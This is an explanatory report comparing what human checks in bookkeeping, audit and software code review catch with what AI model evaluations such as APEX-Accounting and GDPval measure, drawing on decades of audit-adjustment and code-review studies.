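# What human checking inside real workflows catches that model evaluations miss

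## How work is checked and how AI models are tested

A human check is any step at which a person other than the producer of a piece of work can notice and correct an error before anyone uses the work. Accounting, radiology, software and publishing have many such steps. A rule or procedure prescribes formal checks, such as a required second signature. Informal checks follow no set procedure and happen when somebody asks a casual question, remembers last year's figure or senses that something looks wrong.

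AI models now do much of the same work. Developers and researchers judge them mostly by model evaluations, which are tests on set tasks. These tests compare the output with a fixed answer, or have human raters or an automated grader (a program) score it. The people who would correct the work in an office or a hospital usually take no part, so the tests don't show which errors those people would catch that the tests miss, or what happens to those errors when AI removes a human check, overloads it or takes it over.

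### Four workflows

A company's bookkeeper records each bill and payment. At the end of the month, staff finalise the figures for the period, a process called the close. They match the accounts against bank statements and invoices (reconciliation), add costs that have not yet been billed (accruals), and look into large differences from the budget or from last year (variance analysis). Once a year an outside auditor examines the result. Universities publish their own procedures, which show the formal checks. The University of California, San Francisco's fiscal-close policy, *300-45*, calls for independent validation and approval of every journal entry before posting. The University of Georgia's *Best Practices* call for dated sign-offs from both the preparer of a reconciliation and a separate reviewer. Where an office is too small to separate such duties, the University of Louisville's *Account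 Reconciliations* policy has the supervisor review and approve everything.

Informal checks leave less of a record. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) lists casual conversation with a client's staff among the inexpensive ways auditors find errors. The line between formal and informal checks is also not sharp. Under *AS 2305*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates American auditors, an auditor may compare recorded amounts with what earlier periods and budgets would suggest. This is a formal comparison, but the auditor forms the expectation from their own understanding of the business.

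A radiographer confirms the patient's identity, takes the scan and repeats it if the patient moved. A radiologist then reads the images and writes a report for the treating doctor. Some screening programmes add double reading, in which two radiologists examine the same images, with a procedure for settling disagreements. The identity check and the second reading are formal checks. Other checks are informal, such as when the radiographer mentions a recent fall that the request form left out, or the treating doctor calls because the report does not fit the patient.

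A programmer who wants to change a software project submits the proposed change as a pull request. Automated tests check it first, with no person involved. A reviewer then reads the change, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it (accept it into the code). Many projects require an approval before merging, which makes the review formal. Much of the knowledge a reviewer uses is not written in any rule. For example, a reviewer may remember that another team relies on behaviour the change removes.

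An article passes from its writer to an editor, who questions the argument and structure. At publications that employ one, a fact-checker then compares the statements with their sources and may call the people in the story. A copy editor corrects the language last. These are formal checks where the publication requires them. But the copy editor may also notice an error that no procedure tells them to look for, such as a forty-year-old man said to have fought in a war that ended fifty years ago.

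### How a model evaluation works

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) built a test that is closer to ordinary bookkeeping than most. With help from 42 accounting experts, they invented ten companies, froze each one at a month-end and wrote 160 tasks, such as posting a supplier's bill or reconciling two sets of figures. For each task, the experts wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria, about 14 on average. The model receives the request and access to the company's files, works alone and hands in a final message. A second AI model, the automated grader, receives the request, one criterion and the final message, and returns "met" or "not met". The task ends after grading, so no supplier is paid, no colleague queries the entry and the work doesn't continue into the next month.

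The best of nine models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria in July 2026. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight of its attempts, so a person checking the work would have had many ordinary mistakes to catch. The automated grader was accurate, agreeing with the majority of three human experts on 97.1% of a sample of 1,687 criteria. The evaluation is limited by its criteria, which by design cover only the final answer and only what the request asks for.

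Even when human experts grade the work, a model evaluation can leave out conditions found in real workflows. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI test that covers 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled work by models and human experts. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. But the requests contained the full context, the model had one attempt, and the researchers left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, omitting details such as where to find a figure in the files, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse. OpenAI says the design does not capture cases where a model would need to build context or improve its work over several drafts.

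GDPval also includes a calculation that puts a person back into the process. An expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task if the work is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time

Here *w* is the share of tasks on which raters preferred the model's work to the human expert's, 39% for GPT-5. An average task took an expert 404 minutes, and reviewing the model's version took 109. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the expert, but the process was 1.12 times as fast once review and repair were included. That figure assumes that the reviewer recognises every inferior piece of work. If the reviewer misses half of them, the formula shows a larger speed-up even though the inferior work is delivered. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation does not account for the damage catastrophic mistakes can do.

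Most published tests have been further from the workplace than these two. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching with a fixed answer for at least part of their scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In most tests, a mistake doesn't affect later work. One exception is AccountingBench, a 2025 test on a year of one real software company's books, described in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. The strongest models were typically within 1 percent of the human accountants' balances after the first month's close, but did worse in later months. Those models are now out of date, but few tests have copied the design.

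Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, treat a system's behaviour in use as a function of the model, the prompts and software around it, and the context, which includes the users and whoever oversees the work. Human checks are part of that context. A test of the model alone shows how the system will behave in use only if the prompts, software and context stay fixed or make no difference. For the paper, two coders also reviewed eleven benchmarks, most of them used to judge whether models behave as intended. None scored whether an output helps its user to check it, and only one fully scored the realism of the workflow.

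This is a good argument against using a test score to predict how a model will perform in real work, but it doesn't establish whether the score is too optimistic or too pessimistic. A colleague may fix an output that failed the test in ten seconds, and an output that passed may do damage that no criterion covered. The American standards agency NIST similarly describes such tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as a common tool that cannot meet every objective of evaluation.

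### A correct entry that is wrong for the firm

Suppose a firm receives a $4,800 invoice from its cleaning contractor for November, due in thirty days. The firm asks a model to record the invoice under cleaning costs with the right supplier, amount and due date. The model does so correctly, and an automated grader gives it full marks.

But the cleaning contractor missed one of the four weeks, and the office manager agreed with them by phone to pay $3,600. Nobody wrote this down. The entry matches the bill, but the firm does not owe the full amount. In a real office, the mistake might come out when the office manager sees the monthly figures, or when the bookkeeper happens to ask about the cleaners.

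A test designer could add a note of the call to the files, and good designers do something similar. Benchek and colleagues, for example, planted contradictions in their companies' documents. But the test files would then contain a written record of the fact, whereas nobody in the office had written it down.

The same invoice can go wrong in other ways, and it helps to keep five kinds of error apart.

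| Kind of error | On the cleaning invoice | What a person must know to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Against the stated task | The entry reads $8,400 | The request and the invoice |
| Against local practice | The firm charges warehouse cleaning to the warehouse; the entry charges head office | How this firm keeps its books |
| Against facts outside the document | The firm agreed to pay only $3,600 | The telephone call |
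| By omission | A separate bill for window cleaning is late, and November closes without that cost | What normally arrives each month |
| By making later work harder | The description reads "services" and the invoice is not attached | What the auditor will ask for in spring |

The kinds overlap, and one error can belong to two of them. Formal checks also cover more than the first row. Indiana University's *Overview of account reconciliation*, for example, includes a check for omissions, in which staff make sure that no expected transactions are missing. Model evaluations are best at catching errors against the stated task. They can catch the other four kinds only if the designer anticipated the error and gave the grader a way to detect it. In software, Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a model's code can pass that coding benchmark's tests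 and still introduce bugs the tests do not cover.

### Errors caught and errors missed

Records of corrections are easy to misread because they list the errors reviewers caught but not the ones they missed. A reviewer who corrects 60 errors in a year has a catch rate (the share of the errors present that a check finds) of 60% if the work contained 100 errors, but 10% if it contained 600. The record would look the same in both cases.

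The number of errors found also depends on how hard people looked for them. Caster and colleagues treat making errors and detecting them as separate processes. They describe how an auditor who judges a client to be low-risk plans fewer tests and so finds fewer errors, which then seems to confirm the judgment.

Worse, the errors found may differ in kind from the errors missed. Caster and colleagues cite five studies of confirmations, a procedure in which auditors ask customers whether the balance on their account is right. Researchers had deliberately put equal numbers of overstatements and understatements into the accounts, but the confirmations detected more of the overstatements. Customers are presumably quicker to object to a balance that is too high than to one that is too low. Anyone who saw only the detected errors would have wrongly concluded that the accounts contained more overstatements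 than understatements.

In a workflow with several checks, the value of one check depends on both its catch rate and what the other checks would miss. In the earlier example, the reviewer catches 60 of 100 errors. Suppose later checks would have found 55 of those 60 anyway. The other five are the reviewer's unique catches, meaning errors that every other check in the workflow would have missed. Without the reviewer, those five would become escaped errors, which pass every check and reach the client, patient or reader. This arithmetic makes the large assumption that everyone else would keep working as before. An author who knows that no reviewer is coming may take more care, and an auditor with 55 extra errors to deal with may have less time for the rest.

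### Two expectations

One view is that human checkers catch errors that tests miss. They know the firm, the patient or the codebase, and they hear things that are never written down. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a position paper, reports a recurring pattern in which systems with strong benchmark scores are not reliably useful in practice. If missing context explains much of that gap, a workplace that drops its checkers because a model scored well also loses the context they supplied.

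The opposite view is that many of these checks are weak, and that a program or a second AI model could replace them with little loss. This view also has some support. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body for the audit profession, passes on guidance to auditors that a sign-off alone is little or no evidence that a review works. People may also defer to the machine they are supposed to be checking, which is known as automation bias. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, describing a field study of accountants who use AI, reports that senior staff step in when the system's confidence drops, whereas junior staff are more likely to accept its output even when the system has flagged it as uncertain.

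The disagreement is mostly about how many errors only the human checker catches. If the first view is right, removing a checker should let through errors that nobody else in the workflow finds, and many of these should be of kinds that the model's test never scored. If the second is right, removing the checker saves the firm some working hours and barely changes the number of errors that get through.

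## Audit files: how accountants came across the errors they corrected

Knowing how a checker came across an error helps us judge whether it is a unique catch. Auditors have recorded this for decades in their working papers, the file of evidence behind an audit. Researchers have been counting and sorting the errors in those files since the 1970s. When a company corrects an error that an auditor found in its accounts, accountants call the correction an audit adjustment.

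### What first signalled an error

*Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors* (Hylas and Ashton, 1982) examined 152 audits by Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., then one of the largest accounting firms. It covered 281 errors, up to five from each company, and the auditors described what first alerted them to each one. Three inexpensive procedures signalled 45.6% of all the errors and 54.9% of the large ones.

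Auditors found some errors through analytical review, in which they compared a figure with what other figures would lead them to expect. If a wholesaler's electricity cost is a twelfth lower than last year's and nothing about the building has changed, a monthly bill may be missing. They found others by talking to the client's staff. A warehouse supervisor might mention that a batch of heaters still listed as stock went back to the supplier in December. Finally, they drew on expectations from prior years. If the client booked January sales in December last year, the auditor looks for the same mistake this year.

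The other common source was tests of details, in which the auditor compares individual entries with invoices or contracts, or redoes the calculation. Letters asking customers to confirm what they owe and physical inspection, such as counting stock, together found only 2.9% of the errors, although outsiders often associate these procedures with auditing.

The most common causes of error included cut-off and accrual mistakes, personnel problems such as staff turnover, and a lack of accounting knowledge. A cut-off mistake puts a transaction in the wrong period, and an accrual mistake leaves out or misjudges a cost that nobody has billed yet. These causes help explain why the low-effort procedures did so well. Suppose a landlord bills rent quarterly, the last bill of the year is late, and a new bookkeeper who doesn't know the billing schedule leaves out that quarter's rent. An auditor who starts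 from the recorded entries will miss the omission, because every entry matches its invoice. An auditor who remembers last year's rent will notice that a quarter of it is missing.

The errors that auditors correct can be large. Caster and colleagues cite a review by Kinney and Martin (1994) of nine studies covering more than 1,500 audits. On average, a company's adjustments together lowered earnings and assets by two to eight times the material amount, which is the smallest misstatement that would influence someone who relies on the accounts.

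### Later counts

Other researchers repeated the exercise at other firms. Kreutzfeldt and Wallace (1986) collected 1,506 errors from 260 audits by Arthur Andersen. Caster and colleagues report that the same three procedures signalled at least a third of them. Wright and Ashton (1989), in *Identifying Audit Adjustments with Attention-Directing Procedures*, studied 368 proposed adjustments from 186 audits by another large firm and reported that the procedures signalled about half. The three are usually called attention-directing procedures, as in that title. They direct an auditor's attention to something odd without proving that it is wrong.

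Bell and Knechel (1994) studied 259 errors from 28 audits of property and casualty insurers. Analytical procedures and questions to the client uncovered over 56% of them. Recomputing figures and tracing entries back to their source documents (vouching) uncovered 28%. The accounts most prone to error were those for reinsurance and for loss reserves, which are estimates of what the insurer will have to pay on claims. Analytical procedures and questions may have done so well in these audits because an estimate has no invoice to compare it with.

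The exception is *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003), which covers the largest errors, up to five per company, from 58 Norwegian audits for 1997. All the companies had at least partly computerised their accounts, most of them more than ten years earlier.

| Study | Audits | Errors | Share first signalled by the three procedures |
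|---|---|---|---|
| Hylas and Ashton | 152 | 281 | 45.6% |
| Kreutzfeldt and Wallace | 260 | 1,506 | At least a third |
| Wright and Ashton | 186 | 368 | 50.3% |
| Bell and Knechel | 28 | 259 | Over 56%, from two of the three |
| Austen and colleagues | 58 | 240 | 28.9% |

Austen and colleagues suggest that auditors had come to find detailed testing more effective or efficient than relying on the computer system's own controls. But in their data, attention-directing procedures were just as likely to have found errors in computerised parts of the accounts as errors elsewhere, which is evidence against the idea that computers made the informal procedures obsolete. The two studies also differ in country, decade and number of audit firms, any of which could account for the drop. The Norwegian result has a precedent in Houghton and Fogarty's (1991) study of 480 audits, where tests of details also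 found most of the errors.

The breakdown by procedure is more informative than the total.

| What first signalled the error | Wright and Ashton | Austen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the client's staff | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| Analytical procedures | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| Expectations from prior years | 21.5% | 6.9% |
| Tests of details | 47.5% | 61.9% |
| Confirmation letters | Not reported | 5.0% |
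| Observing the stock count | Not reported | 3.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Nearly all the drop came from the two procedures that rely on comparisons with other figures or earlier errors. In both studies, accountants found about one error in seven by questioning staff.

These procedures may also be less informal than they appear, since auditing standards provide for analytical review. If only questions to staff and expectations from prior years count as informal, the share falls to 34.8% in the earlier study and 21.1% in the later one. Even these figures are generous, because the questions may include scheduled ones to the finance director as well as casual ones to warehouse staff. The studies show that auditors found many errors by means other than comparing an entry with a document, but they are weaker evidence for the value of chance remarks.

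### The order of the work

These percentages show which procedure first signalled an error, so they depend on the order in which auditors work. Auditors generally talk to staff and compare totals early, because this takes little effort and helps them plan the rest of the audit.

In a hypothetical audit, the accounts contain ten errors. In the first week, the auditor finds five through informal procedures (conversations and comparisons). In the second week, the auditor tests invoices. These tests would have found six errors on their own, but four are already known, so they add two. The auditor attributes five of the seven errors found, or 71%, to the informal procedures. If the invoice tests had come first, they would have found six of the seven, and the informal procedures would have added only the one that the invoice tests miss.

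None of these researchers had a second team audit the same accounts in the opposite order, so they couldn't measure what share of errors would have escaped if auditors had stopped talking to people. That share could be much lower than 45.6%. Similarly, confirmation letters may account for so few of the errors found partly because the replies arrive late, though experiments with deliberately false amounts show that customers also miss errors.

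How much the procedures overlap probably depends on whether an error repeats. Caster and colleagues report that auditors had begun to test samples of only 25 to 30 transactions. If 2% of a firm's invoices contain the same mistake, a random sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance is less than 1% if a single invoice out of 4,000 is wrong. Auditors improve these odds by picking out large items, but a sample will usually miss a one-off error of ordinary size unless somebody tells them where to look. Such errors are common. Houghton and Fogarty traced 64% of the 2,272 errors they studied to transactions outside routine processing.

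A question and a test can also work together. The supervisor's remark about the heaters suggests that the stock figure is too high, and the auditor then pulls the shipping papers to find out by how much. Austen and colleagues describe detailed tests as following up the first signal in this way. It makes little sense to credit only one of the two with catching the error, since the auditor would have tested other papers without the remark and needed the shipping papers to confirm it.

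Comparison is also a poor substitute for detailed testing. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures* cites an official panel that reviewed audit working papers in 2000 and judged analytical procedures too weak in 20% of the cases where they were the main test of an area. What works also depends on the client's internal controls. Wright and Ashton found that procedures using the client's own accounting data were more informative where controls were strong, while evidence from outside the accounting records signalled relatively more errors where controls were weak. One would expect this, since last year's figure is a poor guide to this year's if both are unreliable.

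### Errors missing from the files

The order of the work affects which procedure gets credit for finding an error. A more basic problem is that the files, like any record of corrections, leave out the errors nobody found. This is Caster and colleagues' main objection to this line of research, because there is little evidence that detected errors resemble undetected ones.

Several habits of auditors give reason for doubt. In one cited study, auditors followed a standard programme of tests in more than two-thirds of the audits. This may work for common errors, but it can discourage auditors from adding a test for an unusual one. Auditors also tend to repeat last year's procedures, and if their time budget is too tight, they may sign off a test they did carelessly or skipped. When they find an error in a sample, they often decide it is a special case and correct it without estimating how many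 similar errors the untested transactions contain.

The critique applies most strongly to expectations from prior years, which can be self-confirming, as a low risk rating can. An auditor who found errors in the stock figures last year will look harder at the stock this year, and will probably find more errors there. As a remedy, Caster and colleagues propose auditing every transaction in an account that auditors have already tested in the usual way, to see what they missed. This would also show which later test found each missed error. It would be expensive, which is presumably why researchers prefer to count the errors already recorded in the files.

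Even a detected error may stay in the accounts. The auditor proposes an adjustment, and management can decline to record it if the amount seems too small to matter. In the Norwegian audits, companies waived about a third of the errors in the sample. The waived errors averaged $136,900, and the corrected ones $280,500. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, examined a large sample of audits that the PCAOB had inspected. Waived adjustments were associated with more material misstatements, incentives to reach an earnings target, and more proposed adjustments the following year. A count of the errors checkers notice therefore overstates how many they prevent, unless someone also tracks what happened to each one.

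### Mistakes in the auditor's own report

Some errors get past every reviewer and into print, where anyone can count them. Beyer, Draeger and Rapley looked for them in the audit report, the short statement in a company's annual filing giving the auditor's opinion on the accounts. Several members of the audit team review this text, up to the partner in charge. Partners told the researchers that they review it at least as carefully as the rest of the audit.

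According to a draft of their study (*Audit Engagement Review*, 2020), Beyer, Draeger and Rapley read 1,875 audit reports from 2017 and 2018 and found at least one error in about 8% of them. They counted an error as major if it broke the PCAOB's rules on a report's content, and as minor if it was a language mistake. One report lacked the audit firm's signature. Another referred to "interal" control, which a spelling checker would have flagged. Reports were more likely to contain errors when the team finished close to the filing deadline.

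The researchers argue that a team that overlooks a mistake on its most visible page, even one as harmless as a missing letter, may have been inattentive elsewhere too. The published version, *Audit process ineffectiveness* (Beyer, Draeger and Rapley, 2024), supports this. Companies whose audit reports contained errors were more likely to disclose later that the accounts themselves had been wrong. Some did so through a restatement, which withdraws and corrects published accounts, and others through an out-of-period adjustment, which corrects an old error in the current year's figures.

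The link with restatements needs some caution, because the 2020 draft found a link only with out-of-period adjustments. Disorder at a company could also explain the link, by producing both wrong accounts and a rushed auditor. The researchers allowed for known weaknesses in the company's controls and also looked at the same partners' other clients, outside the original sample. Partners with above-average error rates in their reports had more out-of-period adjustments at those clients too, although the result was only borderline significant. This suggests that the reviewer is at least partly responsible. It also supports the less flattering view of human checks, since several experienced people with every reason to get one page right still let through mistakes that a program could have caught.

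Regulators also inspect finished audits for what the auditors missed. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that inspectors found too little evidence behind 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in the 2022 and 2023 cycles, and 20% in 2024. The inspection reports of August 2026 show a striking further improvement. The post discusses whether the firms have become better or the regulator more lenient under political pressure.

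### Computerised books and books kept by AI

None of these studies covers accounts kept by an AI model. The nearest precedent is the move from paper to computers, which changed the causes of error considerably. Austen and colleagues repeated many of the questions Bell and others had asked auditors about audits in 1988, when only 56% of the companies had computerised systems. An error could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

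| Cause the auditor gave | 1988 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone worked out a figure wrongly by hand | 39.7% | 7.8% |
| An appropriate control was missing | 24.1% | 47.3% |
| Staff did not apply a control properly | 21.7% | 36.6% |
| A control was poorly designed | 13.0% | 27.6% |
| Accounting staff had too much work | 11.0% | 22.9% |
| The auditor disagreed with management's judgement | 26.1% | 16.5% |

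Manual arithmetic errors largely disappeared, and control failures replaced them. In 1997, auditors attributed 53.2% of the errors in computerised parts of the accounts to a missing control, compared with 37.1% of those elsewhere. They attributed only 2.1% of all errors to the computer system itself. Austen and colleagues suspect that companies installed systems faster than they designed controls for them, but acknowledge that other changes may have contributed. Auditors who test controls more closely will also attribute more errors to control failures.

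If firms hand bookkeeping to AI models, cut-off and accrual mistakes seem the most likely to persist. Wright and Wright (1996), in *The Relationship Between Assessment of Internal Control Strength and Error Occurrence, Impact and Cause*, found that routine errors became more frequent as controls weakened, whereas cut-off errors were relatively common whether controls were strong or weak. Cut-off errors often arise because the information is late or is held by someone outside the accounts department. A model without December's electricity bill is in the same position as a clerk without it. In either case, comparing the electricity total with last year's, or asking the building manager, should reveal the missing expense.

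Personnel problems will change more. Using a model avoids staff turnover and busy-season backlogs in the work it takes over, but the people who supervise it can still resign or fall behind. Heavy workload was already a more frequent cause of error in the computerised parts of the Norwegian accounts than in the others. Supervisors may also trust the output too readily, as the junior staff in the Stanford field study did. Routine errors may not disappear as arithmetic errors did, since the models in AccountingBench drifted further from the correct balances as the months went by.

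Auditors may learn less from questioning staff when a model has replaced the bookkeeper. Asked about an odd entry, a bookkeeper may remember hesitating over it, or recall that the sales manager promised a correction that never came. A model can answer questions about the documents it received, but not about a conversation that nobody recorded. The auditor could still ask the warehouse supervisor and the office manager, but would have to seek them out, whereas a bookkeeper might have heard their news in the corridor without asking.

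Auditors' expectations from prior years depend on errors recurring. If a company replaces its model during the year, the new one may make different mistakes, and last year's file would then be a poor guide. But if many companies use the same model, it may make the same mistake in all their books, and an auditor who finds it at one client will know where to look for it at the next.

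## Code review records: what reviewers ask programmers to change

Software projects keep a fuller record of corrections than auditors do. The review tool usually stores the programmer's original code, the written comments and each revised version, so researchers can see what a reviewer asked for and how the programmer responded. They have sorted thousands of these comments and changes by hand, and most have nothing to do with bugs.

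### Two kinds of defect

The most widely used scheme comes from *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009). It distinguishes functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs, from evolvability defects, which make the code harder to understand or change, more prone to error, or out of line with the project's standards.

Suppose a firm charges $25 on any invoice that is 30 or more days late. This function has a functional defect:

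```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    if days_late > 30:
        return 25
    return 0
```

A customer who is exactly 30 days late pays nothing, because the programmer wrote `>` instead of `>=`. The next version charges the right fee every time, but it has an evolvability defect:

```python
def f(x):
    if x >= 30:
        return 25
    return 0
```

A reader can't tell what this function is for, or what 30 and 25 stand for. A programmer who has to raise the fee next year may overlook it. The first function would fail an automated test that tries 29, 30 and 31 days, and the second would pass.

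Evolvability defects come in three groups. Documentation defects are unclear names and missing or wrong comments. Visual defects include bad indentation. Structural defects include duplicated code, code in the wrong part of the program and needlessly complicated solutions.

These defects cost money later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments, each comparing a well-structured program with a badly structured one that did the same job. Changes and repairs took 28% to 36% longer in the badly structured programs.

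### Reviews at a company and in a classroom

Mäntylä and Lassenius studied a company that makes software for engineering design. It kept no detailed record of what its reviews found, so Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings and recorded them. The researchers also collected defect lists from 23 student groups that had reviewed short Java programs.

The company's reviewers found 388 defects and the students found 371. About 75% of these did not affect what the program visibly did. Functional defects made up about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students, and the rest were false alarms.

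In both settings the programmers had tested their code before the review, which removed many functional defects. As with the audit files, the procedure that comes first gets the credit. Mäntylä and Lassenius compared their figures with those from other studies, including one of code that had passed only minimal tests, where functional defects made up a larger share of what reviewers found. The 75% therefore describes what reviewers find after testing, and they might find many more functional defects in untested code. Testing first matters less for evolvability defects, since a test that only runs the program would miss them anyway.

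The students also had a reason to pad their lists, because their grades depended partly on how many defects they reported. But the professionals found more of the defects that require knowledge of a large program. Structural problems made up 55% of their evolvability defects, compared with 44% of the students'. Some of these problems involved code that belonged elsewhere in the program. Others involved code that duplicated a function already in the project, which a reviewer can only point out if they know the function exists.

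### From comments to changes

In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified the changes programmers made to the code during review, because programmers may ignore a reviewer's comments. The researchers looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code continuously, but only two turned out to do so. These were ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the movement of molecules.

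The researchers sorted over 1,400 changes and found a split close to the earlier one. Other researchers later did the same with 1,510 changes from Android and two Java projects, JGit and Java-client, and found an even higher share of evolvability changes.

| Code under review | Items sorted | Share concerning evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering-design company | 388 defects | 77%, without false alarms |
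| Student programs | 371 defects | 85%, without false alarms |
| ConQAT, random sample | 892 changes | 81% |
| ConQAT, latest tasks | 361 changes | About 75% |
| GROMACS | 216 changes | 69% |
| Android, JGit and Java-client | 1,510 changes | About 90% |

These shares are approximate. In all three studies, the researchers counted doubtful cases as functional, so the evolvability shares are, if anything, too low. In the study of Android and the Java projects, a second rater agreed with the first on the category of 91% of a sample of changes. But two people who each labelled 90% of the changes as evolvability at random would agree 82% of the time. The broad pattern is reliable because it recurs in different languages and organisations, but the label on any one change is less certain.

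The pattern may also be specific to human reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI reviewer CodeRabbit focused more on functional concerns than on evolvability, but its functional comments were more likely to be invalid.

### Changes without a comment

Programmers discarded between 7% and 35% of the review comments in Beller and colleagues' samples. They acted on more than 90% of the comments at ConQAT and 65% at GROMACS. Between 10% and 22% of the changes were not prompted by a written comment. ConQAT's developers said that nearly all of these were the code author's own idea. The project requires reviewers to write down any suggestion they make aloud, so few of these changes probably came from conversations.

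A log of comments can therefore include requests that programmers ignored and omit changes that they made. Suppose a log contains 100 comments, each asking for one change. The programmers discard 20 of them and make the other 80 changes, plus 20 that nobody requested in writing. The number of changes equals the number of comments, but only 80 of the changes appear in the log.

The gap can be much larger. In the study of Android and the Java projects, 61% to 81% of the changes did not come from a review comment, depending on the project. At Android's rate of 65%, the 80 requested changes in the example would come with about 146 others. The researchers counted only comments in Gerrit, the projects' review tool, so some of those changes may have started with a chat message or a conversation in person.

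How much reviewers contribute to the corrections programmers make on their own is unclear. Beller and colleagues found such corrections only in tasks where a reviewer had also asked for at least one change. A comment on one line may make the programmer reread the rest. But the pattern could also arise because code that is accepted at once has no further round in which the programmer could correct anything.

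Review records are often empty. In the GROMACS sample and the later ConQAT sample, more than half of the tasks passed review without any changes. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments. When a reviewer approves a pull request without writing anything, the record looks the same whether they read every line and found no fault or never opened the file.

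### What a simpler program could have found

Some code review doesn't need a person. *Concerns identified in code review* (Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe, 2022) sorted 417 concerns that reviewers had raised in seven open-source Java projects into 116 types, using much finer categories than the earlier studies. The most common type, with 22 cases, was an unnecessary space at the end of a line.

The researchers then asked whether a program could have found each concern without false alarms or misses. Existing tools could have found 22% of the concerns, and simple new rules another 16%, for a total of 38%. Only 32% of the 116 types of concern consisted entirely of concerns that a program could detect.

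What remained for people differed greatly by subject:

| Subject of the concern | Concerns | Needed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the code | 61 | 0 |
| Documentation for users of the code | 68 | 31 |
| Logic and functionality | 59 | 57 |
| Design | 31 | 31 |

Reviewers were spending time on spaces and brackets that a free tool could have flagged, but the tools could detect almost none of the logic problems. These tools follow fixed rules, such as a maximum line length, so the 62% that needed a person is not an estimate of what today's AI models would miss.

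Of the 116 types of concern, 50 appeared only once, so a model evaluation with criteria for only the most common types would miss many rare ones. The researchers then sorted 20 more concerns, and all of them fitted existing types. This suggests the list was nearly complete for these projects, but 20 is a small sample.

### What Microsoft's programmers expected

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what programmers at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. The researchers watched and interviewed 17 employees as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 comments from 200 review discussions.

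Finding defects was the main reason for review for 44% of the programmers and 44% of the managers. But only 78 of the comments, or 14%, concerned a defect. Of those, 65 were about logic, mostly simple mistakes such as forgetting a special case. Six were about high-level problems and five about security. The largest category of comments, at 29%, was code improvements unrelated to correctness.

The second-largest category was understanding. Reviewers asked why the author had made a change, and the author explained. Many interviewees called understanding a change the hardest part of reviewing. In the survey, programmers said finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Reviewers who didn't know the code tended to look for obvious mistakes or comment on formatting. One senior developer had often seen reviewers discuss formatting while missing security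 problems.

The programmers also valued review because it spread knowledge. All but one of those interviewed mentioned learning from it, and some programmers added colleagues as optional reviewers just to keep them informed. The evidence for this benefit comes mainly from what people told the researchers, since only 12 of the 570 comments were specifically about passing on knowledge. The review record may not show that a programmer learned how the payment system works by reading a change, but that knowledge could help them catch an error when someone else changes the system six months later.

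### Do reviews find bugs?

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft indicated a possible defect, and even fewer indicated a defect serious enough to block the change. At least half of all the comments concerned maintainability.

Czerwonka and colleagues object as much to the time review takes. Developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and half of the reviews took more than about a day to get all the necessary approvals. When a reviewer was new to a part of the code, programmers found only 33% of the comments useful, compared with 67% by the reviewer's third time there. The researchers would keep code review, but they want companies to choose more carefully where to use it.

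The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that the share of review comments that are about bugs is not the share of bugs that reviewers catch. If a reviewer finds every bug in a program but also writes many comments about names and spacing, this share will be low. It will be 100% for a reviewer who comments only on bugs, even if they miss most of them.

The post adds that if each review had four comments, more than half of the reviews would include one about a defect, which is slightly too high. Four comments at 15% each give an average of 0.6 comments about defects per review, but some reviews would have two or three and many would have none. If such comments were scattered at random, 48% of reviews would have at least one (1 − 0.85⁴), which is still a lot given the claim that code review doesn't find bugs. The figure of four comments is an assumption,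 and Czerwonka and colleagues do not report the actual number.

Entropic Thoughts also cites direct evidence from two books. According to the first, from 2003, review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more working time. The second, from 2010, suggests that a reviewer who reads slowly enough finds roughly one defect every ten minutes in the first hour. These figures are more relevant than a share of comments, but they are hard to compare with the Microsoft data. Mäntylä and Lassenius warn that researchers define a defect in very different ways, and some count every change to the program. Finding one defect every ten minutes is much less impressive if most of the defects are unclear names rather than bugs.

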